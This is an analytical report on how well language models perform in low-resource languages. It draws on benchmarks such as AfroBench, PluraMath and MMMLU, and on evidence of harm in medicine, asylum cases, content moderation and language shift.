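Conneau and colleagues also found that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first improved its performance in languages with little data, because it could apply what it had learned from other languages. Beyond a certain number of languages, performance fell overall, which they called the curse of multilinguality. The problem should be less severe in today's chatbots because larger models have more capacity, but outsiders can't check this because companies rarely publish how much text they use in each language.

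Further training on neglected languages does not reliably close the gap. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of tests in African languages to compare the small open model Llama 3 8B with two versions that other developers had trained further. The original model averaged 28.6, the version trained on text in 100 languages averaged 30.0, and the version trained on five African languages and English averaged 19.3. This last version scored 0 on labelling parts of speech and almost 0 on mathematics, so the extra training may have damaged its ability to follow test instructions. The average also covers many languages outside those five.

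### What carries over from English

Sharing parameters helps by allowing cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. Names, numerals, borrowed words and translated texts connect the languages, and training leads the model to process sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. A model that learned how to calculate percentages from English textbooks can then calculate them for a question in Amharic, if it understands the question. But it can't learn Amharic verb endings from English textbooks, or the name of a local official whom no English text mentions.

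Translating questions into English before giving them to a model can help show whether it lacks the knowledge or misreads the questions. On *IrokoBench*, a set of tests that people translated from English into 17 African languages, machine translation back into English narrowed the gap for larger models. These models evidently had some of the knowledge already and lost points because they misread the questions.

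*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tried the same with mathematics, but most models gained little. Asking models to reason in English about questions in other languages also had little benefit. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because models already read many of the languages in PluraMath, such as Polish and Turkish, well. The translation program was also small, and a single wrong word can make a mathematics problem unsolvable.

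Reading transfers between languages more easily than writing. A model may need to recognise only a borrowed word or a team's name to tell whether an article is about sport or politics. To write a sentence, it must choose every word, ending and accent correctly. If it gets each word right 95% of the time, a 20-word sentence will be free of errors only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) similarly attributes low translation scores to the need to both understand one language and write another. In its tests, Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

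### AfroBench

AfroBench is one of the broadest measurements of the gap. Ojo and colleagues built it from 22 datasets, some native and some translated, covering 15 tasks in 64 African languages. On the full collection, GPT-4o averaged 59.6 out of 100, and the best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 47.7. Where labelled examples existed for a task, smaller, older models trained on them beat the general-purpose models by about 11.5 points, so labelled data in African languages were still worth collecting.

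A smaller version, with seven tasks in 14 African languages, also includes English. Six of the tasks use translated text, while the first in the table uses requests written by native speakers. The newest model that Ojo and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

| Task | English | African average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests, such as "freeze my account" | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
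| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| School and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

Sorting scores highest and translation lowest, which fits the account of reading and writing. But the translation score measures how many short sequences of letters match a reference translation, so it is not a percentage of correct answers, and scores for different target languages are only roughly comparable.

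The gap has narrowed less than the averages suggest. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages, a difference of 19.1 points. With GPT-4.1 the difference was five points smaller, but four of those five came from a lower score in English. Its English score on MMLU fell from 88.0 to 71.4, which probably reflects the form of its answers more than a loss of knowledge. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2 on the same English test, where guessing would give 25. A scoring program that marks correct answers as wrong can produce a score that low, and can also make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is.

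Open models had much larger gaps. Gemma 3 27B scored 79.5 in English, close to GPT-4.1, but only 52.6 in the African languages. A hospital or ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient data private, would give up much more performance in Hausa or Zulu than in English.

### PluraMath

Mathematics is a good test of transfer because the answers are the same in every language. PluraMath uses 500 problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, that an earlier benchmark offered in 18 mostly high-resource languages. Hämmerl and colleagues translated them into 18 more languages with software, and native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected the results. Fewer than ten Hindi problems needed changes, compared with all 500 in Kazakh. Only six of the 18 added languages belong to the lower classes 1 and 2 of Joshi and colleagues,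 while Hindi, Polish and Turkish are in class 4.

The score gives harder problems more weight. If a₁ to a₄ are the percentages of correct answers at the four levels, from easiest to hardest, the score is (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15. A model that solved every problem at the easiest level and no others would score 6.7.

The 27 models scored on average 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The rank correlation between a language's class and its results was 0.646. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, scored nearly the same in both groups, with 16.2 in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the others.

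The 2.15-point gap looks small partly because most scores were so low. Many models scored below 10 in every language, and a model that scores 4 in English can lose at most 4 points in another language. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, and many models ran out before they had finished. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its answer in the required form only about a quarter of the time. It scored around 6 in both groups of languages, but those scores are a poor measure of how well it does mathematics in either. The limit also leaves less room for reasoning in languages that need more tokens. This could explain some of Amharic's disadvantage, at least for models that reasoned in Amharic.

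GPT-5.4 didn't have this problem. Its answers were short and almost always in the required form, so its result is good evidence that the gap in mathematics has nearly closed for at least one strong commercial model in these languages. It is much weaker evidence about writing, which matters to users such as students, who need an explanation as well as the right number. When native speakers read the reasoning of a selection of models, they found it less coherent in the new languages, and most of the models often switched to English. Hämmerl and colleagues also cite a study by Ovalle and colleagues in which the written reasoning failed to support the answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts.

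### Hausa and Fongbe

Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, measured writing directly by having three commercial models translate 50 English sentences into two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has 58 million speakers by their count, and Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, has 2.3 million. Three evaluators per language, mostly native speakers, rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

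| Model | Hausa | Fongbe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 | 2.8 |

The abstract gives the Hausa ratings as 4.0 to 4.5, but Gemini's was 3.37. Two of the models produced good Hausa, and none produced usable Fongbe. The test was small, with fifty sentences and three evaluators, and the evaluators rated their own ability to read Fongbe at only 3.0 out of 5, because few schools teach people to read it. The English sentences also came from different collections for the two languages. These limitations are unlikely to explain the difference between ratings of 4.46 and 1.05.

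The amount of parallel text doesn't explain it either, judging by the number of sentence pairs. The collections that Adjovi and colleagues used contained 992,266 pairs for Hausa and 915,489 for Fongbe. But when they checked 50 of the Fongbe pairs, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5, about a third were religious, and some were unreadable or in the wrong language, including a supposed Fongbe translation that was romanised Chinese.

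Automatic scores can miss a failure of this size. COMET, the program that Qian and Scherrer used to judge translation quality, gave its highest Fongbe score to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Adjovi and colleagues had left that model out of the human evaluation because its translations scored so poorly on two simpler measures, which count matching words and letters. COMET relies on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages that do not include Fongbe.

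### What an average hides

GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same average rating of 2.8 in the last table, but they are not equally good in each language. GPT-4o Mini is much better in Hausa, and Gemini is the only one of the three models that produces anything recognisable in Fongbe. If a company had tested only Hausa and assumed that other West African languages would be similar, it would have picked the model that does worst, or nearly worst, in Fongbe.

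Averages over more languages also hide the worst results. The mean gap in PluraMath is less than half the gap for Amharic and Chuvash. In AfroBench, Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes of web text, had the best results of the 14 African languages, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, had the worst. Adding another language with strong results would raise the average without improving the results for Wolof. A table of results should therefore give the score for each language, or at least the lowest score.

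The choice of tasks can also hide weak performance. Of the 64 languages in AfroBench, 44 appear in five or fewer of its datasets, often only those for topic classification and translation. A language scored only on topic classification may look well supported even though nobody has tested whether the model can answer questions in it.

The three studies cover models from 2024 to early 2026, the newest being GPT-5.4. Companies have since released stronger models, and the best models of late 2026 may well have smaller gaps. In Fongbe, Gemini would have to gain more than one point out of five, and GPT-4o Mini more than two, to reach 3.37, the lowest rating in Hausa. None of these averages include languages without a benchmark.

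## What does the gap cost people who speak other languages?

How much the gap harms people depends on what they use the software for and what help they would have had without it. Researchers have measured how the quality of medical answers varies by language and how AI use varies by country. The evidence on asylum claims and courts is mostly individual cases. It is plausible that weak technology speeds up the loss of languages, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

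### Medical answers

An early study, *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 2,070 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The questions came from English collections with answers by medical experts. GPT-3.5 then graded its own answers by comparing them with the experts'.

| Compared with the expert's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
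|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and more appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The model graded its own answers, which is not ideal. Medical experts checked 103 grades in each language and agreed with about 94% in English and 84% in Hindi, though the researchers could find only one expert for Hindi. Errors of that size could explain part of the difference in contradictory answers, but could hardly explain the 35-point drop in the top row. Jin and colleagues also asked each question ten times and measured how similar the answers were. Similarity was up to 9.1% lower in Spanish than in English, 28.3% lower in Chinese and 50.5% lower in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker who asked twice was more likely than an English speaker to get different advice.

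GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and all four languages have a lot of digital text. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 newer models in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, after two medical experts had checked and corrected every translated item. On questions with fixed answers, the models scored on average 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. They scored only 5.9 points lower in Thai, about the same drop as in Japanese and Chinese.

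Results varied widely between models. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages, but still answered at least 79% of the items correctly in those three. None of the nine other models got above 60% in them. Three of the nine were specialised medical models, and their gaps ranged from 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not make up for weak Swahili or Zulu.

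Ten of the models also wrote free-form answers to health questions. In Zulu, 59.7% of these answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% in English. Nearly two-thirds of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and almost a third were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. GPT-5.4, however, averaged 4.35 in the lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the others. A language model scored the answers, so these results are weaker evidence than those from questions with fixed answers, but they are consistent with them.

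Speakers of languages with plenty of web text may lose little, even with an older model. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports that GPT-4o, tested on 4,917 cases in ten languages, did about equally well in all of them. Each of the ten accounts for roughly 1% or more of Common Crawl's pages, a far larger share than Amharic or Gujarati has.

Even a weaker answer can be better than the help people have now. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with those from local doctors and nurses. The questions came from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who have only brief medical training. Experts scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether they left out important information. In English, Gemini 2 scored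 an average of 0.83 points higher than the doctors. In Kinyarwanda, the national language, one model produced nothing usable. The other four scored an average of 0.15 points lower than they had in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

The Rwandan result is encouraging, but it does not show that patients would be better off. The experts seem to have liked the models' long, well-organised answers, and the clinicians lost many points for leaving things out. Each exchange was a single question and answer. Linguists had also corrected the transcripts of the spoken questions, which nobody would do in an ordinary clinic.

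Answers that differ between languages can also be correct. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that medical guidelines vary between countries. American doctors decide who needs osteoporosis treatment by combining bone density with a risk tool that uses about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 more. A German answer that differs from the American one may therefore be right for a German patient. Bui and colleagues reviewed the field and found no study of whether users do better with the same answer everywhere or with a locally adapted one. In their survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and language technology researchers were divided.

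The measured loss of quality is large for many open models and small for the best commercial ones. Harm to patients is inferred from that loss. Language barriers do matter in medicine. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites evidence that medical errors more often cause physical harm to American patients with limited English. But adults with limited English are also three times as likely to be uninsured, so it is hard to say how much of their poorer health comes from language.

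### Asylum claims and courts

People who apply for asylum usually tell their story more than once, in interviews and in writing, and officials look for contradictions. A small translation error can create one. In written Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, "I went" and "we went" differ by a single letter. On OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, an anonymous translator described a machine translation from Dari that had turned "I" into "we". The written application no longer matched the applicant's first interview, and the judge rejected the claim.

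The programme was about an investigation by the news site Rest of World, whose *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) opens with a similar case. An American court rejected a Pashto speaker's asylum claim because of a mismatch with her written application. The two accounts may describe the same event.

There is no reliable figure for how often this happens. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. He worked with Respond Crisis Translation, which supplies human translators, so its clients may include an unusual number of people whose first translation went wrong. The group's founder, Ariel Koren, also described an applicant who had called her violent father *mi jefe*, colloquial Spanish for "my dad", which the software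 translated literally as "my boss". According to Futurism, her claim was rejected because of this error. Spanish has an enormous amount of digital text, so more data alone will not prevent such mistakes.

Other reports come from criminal cases. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a working interpreter, mentions a man whom police arrested after software turned a greeting into a threat. In another case, a court excluded evidence because the software failed to convey a police officer's question. Interpreters lose work to translation software, so they have a reason to collect its failures, but they are also among the few people able to spot them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that readers who don't know the original language can't see errors in a fluent translation. For example, a lawyer who reads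 only English has no reason to doubt a clear sentence that says "we".

Courts are starting to deal with the problem. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a British immigration case that raised the question of how much weight a tribunal should give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT.

These cases show that translation errors can do serious harm. The harm is likely more common in low-resource languages, because the software makes more errors in them and fewer people can check its output, but these cases don't prove that. A fair count would need a sample of decided cases, with a professional translator checking each document against the original. It would also have to include applicants who would have had no translation without the software.

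### Content moderation

Social media companies use software and paid moderators to find posts that break their rules. Both can remove harmless posts or leave harmful ones up. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in the Andes. Its final report, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), draws on interviews with users, moderators and company staff and on a survey of 562 frequent users.

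In the survey, 41% of users said that a platform had removed or restricted something they had posted. The figure was 57.8% for Tamil, 42.2% for Quechua, 41.4% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22.4% for Swahili. These are users' own reports, some of the posts probably did break the rules, and the survey had no group of English speakers for comparison. The reported rates don't fall as the amount of data rises, because Tamil has more than three times as much web text as Swahili. Political pressure on platforms may matter more. Two-thirds of the Tamil users whose posts had been removed or restricted thought that the platform wanted to silence their opinions.

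The interviews are more useful for explaining how mistakes happen. Companies hire moderators through contractors and often assume that anyone who speaks a language can judge all its varieties. A Tunisian might have to review posts from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect, and Kenyans handle most of the Swahili posts from Tanzania. Some moderators of Tamil content saw only a machine translation into English, with no indication of the original language. Moderators reported quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour day with an hour's break.

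Moderation rules can also translate badly. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some listed insults meant nothing in Quechua, while real Quechua insults that had no Spanish equivalent stayed up. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based abuse because the American rules did not mention caste.

More training data would not solve most of these problems. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages, also considers causes beyond the shortage of data. JamiiForums, a small Tanzanian platform, has had some success with a different approach, relying mainly on human moderators and assigning them posts from their own country. Users were happier with this approach, but the platform has only three million of them, and a company with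 billions of posts would find it much harder. Elswah and colleagues have documented the failures well, but the error rate in each language remains unknown because companies keep most of their moderation data secret.

### Safeguards

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests and to handle sensitive ones with care. These protections are less reliable in low-resource languages, and researchers have studied them less. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a survey by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 publications on language model safety, which found a large and growing gap between languages in the amount of research.

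*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open models in ten languages, from French and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. Government institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, ran the tests, and reviewers who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, generally within 10 to 15%, even in well-resourced languages such as Chinese and Japanese. On questions about privacy, they did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

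The measured effect is modest, and the evidence is limited. The results come from a single run in each language, and few reviewers checked one another's work. Both models are also now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The tests also found problems that affect people asking ordinary questions. Nonsense and invented facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When a model declined a request in Farsi, the explanation and alternatives it offered were less useful than in English. Companies that check their models automatically may miss such differences. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier summary of the same tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, notes that the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in them, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

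### Who uses AI

If chatbots work badly in a language, its speakers may not use them. Microsoft researchers tried to measure this in *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) by estimating the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 economies. They started with anonymous usage data from Microsoft's products and adjusted it for differences in access to computers and phones.

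A second paper, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* by Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), divides countries by their main national language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with a low-resource language, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. But countries such as Malawi and Laos are also poorer than most, with less electricity and internet access. When the researchers used a statistical model to compare countries with similar income, electricity supply, internet access and age structure, the gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. Most of the raw gap is therefore associated with those other conditions, and at most about a fifth with language. A loss of 2.1 points is still sizeable where only about 10% of working-age people use AI.

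The figures are not strong enough to support Misra and colleagues' conclusion that language is an independent barrier. Their main estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8 points, but the interval includes zero under two of the three other methods they tried. After weighting, the comparison group is equivalent to only about 21 countries without a low-resource language.

Some of the country labels are also questionable. Kenya, Nigeria and Haiti count as high-resource because English or French is an official language, though many of their people speak it poorly or not at all. Indonesia counts as low-resource, yet the paper puts Indonesian in the middle group of languages. Mistakes like these could hide a real effect, and the researchers found similar or larger gaps when they classified countries in other ways. However, they did not control for literacy or schooling, and a country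 where many adults can't read will have fewer chatbot users whatever its language. The result is best read as a hint that language reduces AI use somewhat. A survey of individuals in one country, with questions about the languages they speak and read, would be a better test.

The paper also found no clear change in the adjusted gap between 2024 and 2025, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

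### Does weak technology push people towards another language?

Some writers fear that AI will speed up language shift, in which a community gradually gives up its language for another. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), for example, warns of an increasingly "monolingual economy" but gives no evidence that one is emerging.

The argument is that people find a chatbot works better, and often costs less, in English or Spanish, so they use that language for letters, homework and work. Their own language would then lose some of its uses, and children who look for it online may find little beyond error-ridden Wikipedia articles. Parents would eventually decide that it is of little use and stop passing it on.

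The first step is plausible, and the title *Better to Ask in English* already contains the advice to switch. Evidence is missing for the last step, which decides whether a language survives, because chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022 and language shift usually takes a generation or more. Schools, migration and government policy were driving language shift long before chatbots. The contrast between Cherokee and Kalaallisut shows that digital support alone doesn't determine a language's survival.

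People don't always switch to the language that software handles best. Some of the Quechua speakers whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated. The benefit of avoiding moderation is minor and depends on neglect.

Many speakers of low-resource languages are bilingual, which limits the immediate harm. A Quechua speaker with good Spanish, for example, can use a chatbot in Spanish. The people who can't do this tend to be older or to have had less schooling, and they may also be the people who most need help with forms and medical advice. Bilingualism does less to ease worries about whether these languages will survive, because knowing a second language is what allows speakers to switch to it.

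Better models are a stronger reply because they remove the reason to switch languages. If GPT-5.4 gives equally good medical answers in Zulu and English, a Zulu speaker gains nothing by asking in English. The health workers in Rwanda would lose little by using Kinyarwanda. But this applies only to languages the models handle well, and Fongbe speakers still have good reason to choose French.

Some communities object to relying on large companies to close the gap. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed. It shares the data under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and is meant to ensure that Māori people benefit from the data's use. The broadcaster is concerned that a company could otherwise take the recordings, build a product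 from them and sell it back to Māori speakers.

A community that keeps control of its language technology may have to wait longer for tools that English speakers already have, because a small organisation can build a good speech recogniser but can't afford to train a chatbot that rivals GPT-5.4. It is for the community to decide whether control is worth the wait. Elswah and colleagues found that researchers who had collected data in their own dialects, often with help from students and friends, were frustrated because they felt technology companies ignored them. A higher score in their language would be only part of what these researchers and Te Hiku Media want.

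## Why might a translated benchmark help, and has one done so?

People who build benchmarks for neglected languages hope that exposing a model's weaknesses will lead its developer to fix them. A test shows that a model does badly in Yoruba, for example, and someone publishes the score beside the English one. The developer now has a figure to improve and rivals to beat, so it collects Yoruba text, trains a better model and reports a higher score. Translating an English test is usually the cheapest way to start this process in many languages at once. There is good evidence for the early steps, but little evidence that a published score leads a developer to collect data it would otherwise have ignored.

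### Finding the failures

Fongbe speakers can tell without a benchmark that a chatbot writes bad Fongbe, but the chatbot's developers may need one, because few of them read the language and a good English score gives them no reason to worry. In *LAG-MMLU* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, a language of Kenya. A developer with only the English and Latvian results would have had no warning of the 22-point drop from English to Giriama. The Giriama score also showed that o1 knew some of the language.

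*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* looked for such drops on a larger scale by machine-translating tests of four tasks into 198 languages. It concludes that the languages in existing multilingual benchmarks tend to make models look better at low-resource languages than they are. Benchmark makers need translators and source texts, so they probably choose the better-resourced of the low-resource languages. But some of the low scores in the other languages may come from faulty translation.

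Even a language that has a test may need more. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, though the 48 languages they count would be 22% of their 219. They also found that languages in the bottom three of Joshi's classes typically have tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the top class. In class 0, more than half of the material tests translation or text classification. Tests of safety and instruction following make up about 1% each.

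### Why translate, and what does it cost?

A translated test gives a model the same questions in every language. If it answers a chemistry question correctly in English and wrongly in Yoruba, it probably knows the chemistry and failed because of its Yoruba or the translation. Separately written tests don't allow this comparison. A model that scores 80% on a Turkish school exam and 60% on one in Yoruba may be worse at Yoruba, or the Yoruba exam may be harder.

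A translated question also comes with an answer that experts have already checked and a known level of difficulty in English. This saves a great deal of work. If a new question takes a quarter of an hour to write and check, 14,000 of them take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The writers would have to know law, physics and medicine and be used to writing about them in Yoruba, and the work would have to be repeated for the next language. But translated questions are useful only if the translation is accurate and the questions make sense to people who live elsewhere.

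MMLU has 14,042 test questions. Wu and colleagues assumed a flat 10 cents per item for benchmarks in general. At that rate, translating MMLU would cost about $1,400 per language, which is far too little for professional work. If a question and its four options average 70 words, the whole test has about a million words, or six million characters. Translation software at $20 per million characters would cost $120. A professional translator at 10 cents a word would cost about $100,000. Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, would cost about $50,000 at half the translator's rate.

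These rates are round figures for illustration, and actual prices vary. Translation may cost more in a language with few professional translators, or there may be nobody who can translate a question on college physics. For 14 languages, the total ranges from less than $2,000 with software to about $1.4 million with professionals, so moderate errors in the rates would still leave a large gap.

A shorter test of 500 questions would reduce the cost to $3,500 per language at the same professional rate. The margin of error from the choice of questions would grow from less than one percentage point either way to about four, which is still small compared with a gap of 20 points.

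Whether translation is the usual method depends on what one counts. Wu and colleagues counted benchmarks, while Uppadhyay and colleagues counted every language in them. Suppose six papers each present an original test in two languages, and four papers each present a translated test in four. Then 60% of the papers present original tests, but 16 of the 28 dataset–language pairs, or 57%, are translations. Wu and colleagues also left out machine translation datasets, which consist of translated text by definition and can cover 200 languages each.

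Wu and colleagues' figures show that machine translation was more common than human translation in benchmark papers from 2021 to 2024. Human translators worked on 13.2% of the benchmarks, while Google Translate, OpenAI's GPT models and other software were used for about 19%.

### From a score to a target

Developers often ignore available tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the reports that came with 23 models released between 2024 and 2026, and 35% of the reports included no results on any multilingual dataset. The rest mostly used a few well-known tests. AfroBench and IrokoBench hardly appeared, although both cover many African languages and were available for much of that time. Only four reports included safety tests in languages other than English.

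A translated test lets a developer report scores on one familiar test in many markets. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which presents a set of open multilingual models, compares them with competitors language by language on 11 benchmarks, most of them translated. The benchmarks include Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and two other multilingual versions of the same test. Tables like these make a weak result in one language easy to find, and a competitor can use it in its own advertising.

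Governments have begun to encourage such testing too. At the India AI Impact Summit, companies made voluntary commitments that included stronger evaluation across languages and cultures. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that these could become a box-checking exercise without more money, research and organisations to support them. A company could meet a loosely worded commitment by publishing a table of scores without changing its models.

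### FLORES-200 and Meta's translation model

The clearest case of a test and a better system arriving together is from 2022, when Meta released NLLB-200 (short for "No Language Left Behind") and FLORES-200. NLLB-200 is a model that translates between about 200 languages, and FLORES-200 is a set of sentences that professional translators had put into about as many. To test the model, a researcher has it translate an English sentence into Wolof, for example, and a program compares the result with the human translation. Without FLORES-200, Meta would have had no consistent way to tell which languages the model handled badly.

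The NLLB model reached languages that others had neglected. *AfriQA* (2023) notes that Google Translate supported 133 languages in February 2023 but not Bemba, Fon (also called Fongbe) or Wolof, while NLLB covered all three. Google's translations were somewhat better in the languages that both supported.

This is weak evidence that the test caused the improvement. Meta had already decided to build a 200-language model and needed a test for it. The project also gathered a huge amount of training text, and a translation model cannot learn Wolof from a test set of a few thousand sentences that its developers must keep out of training.

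A test on its own has done little for Fongbe. The language has been in FLORES-200 since 2022, and any developer could download the sentences. Yet four years later, none of the three commercial models that Adjovi and colleagues evaluated produced usable Fongbe. Clean Fongbe text to train on was still scarce, and a low score can at most lead someone to pay for more of it.

### Yoruba and Swahili on the translated MMLU

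OpenAI published MMMLU, its own translation of MMLU, in September 2024. VentureBeat's *OpenAI tackles global language divide with massive multilingual AI dataset release* reports that professional translators translated the test into 14 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also adopted the test. Its technical documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each model's score in each language as a percentage of the same model's English score, and later versions of the page add newer models.

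| Claude model | Test | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | MMMLU | 94.6 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | MMMLU | 96.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.1 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 | MMMLU | 96.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | MMMLU | 97.6 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | MMMLU | 97.5 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | MMMLU | 98.2 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.0 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
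| Opus 4 | MMMLU | 98.0 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | MMMLU | 98.1 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line of models, and Fable 5.2 is the strongest model in the table. The lowest scores make performance look better than it is, because guessing earns 25%. If a model scored 75% in English, 46.1% of that would be about 35%, only ten percentage points above guessing.

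In the Sonnet models, the Yoruba score rose from 65% of the English score to 94%, and Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The small models still trail their English scores by more in Yoruba than in Spanish, which matters because a clinic or school with little money is more likely to use a small, cheap model.

The rise was uneven, and changes in the testing explain some of it. Yoruba scores rose nearly 12 points between Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic tested the newer model with extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Over the next two versions, Yoruba scores rose only three points. Anthropic's newest figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. They use Global-MMLU and the highest reasoning setting, and they exclude questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, at most 1.7% of the total.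 Still, these changes seem unlikely to account for all of Haiku's 34-point rise in Yoruba between versions 4.5 and 5.5.

OpenAI's results show the same order of languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports MMMLU scores as percentages of correct answers. In Yoruba, o3-mini scored 63.7, o4-mini 70.8 and o3, the strongest of these models, 78.0. In Swahili, the same models scored 73.8, 81.3 and 86.0. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test programs and results, o3 scored 93.3 on the English original, 15.3 points above its Yoruba score and 7.3 above its Swahili score. OpenAI stopped updating the collection for new models in July 2025.

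Averages in the same report understate how far its open models trail in Yoruba. At the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b was four points behind o4-mini on average, but less than three behind in French and more than eight behind in Yoruba.

The test may now be too easy to serve as a target for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* reports an average of 93.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in independent runs of a shorter version that includes Yoruba and Swahili. A developer whose model's Yoruba score is already 98.5% of its English score has almost nothing left to gain on this test, even if the model writes Yoruba badly.

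### Would the scores have risen anyway?

Models improved at almost everything during these years, so a rise after September 2024 doesn't show that MMMLU caused it. Scores in African languages were already rising before developers had public tests to optimize for. On the MMLU part of *IrokoBench*, GPT-3.5 averaged 38.1% across 16 African languages, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo averaged 54.2%. The gap with English shrank from 33.9 points to 26.2. *IrokoBench* came out in June 2024, so it can't have influenced either model unless OpenAI had seen it early.

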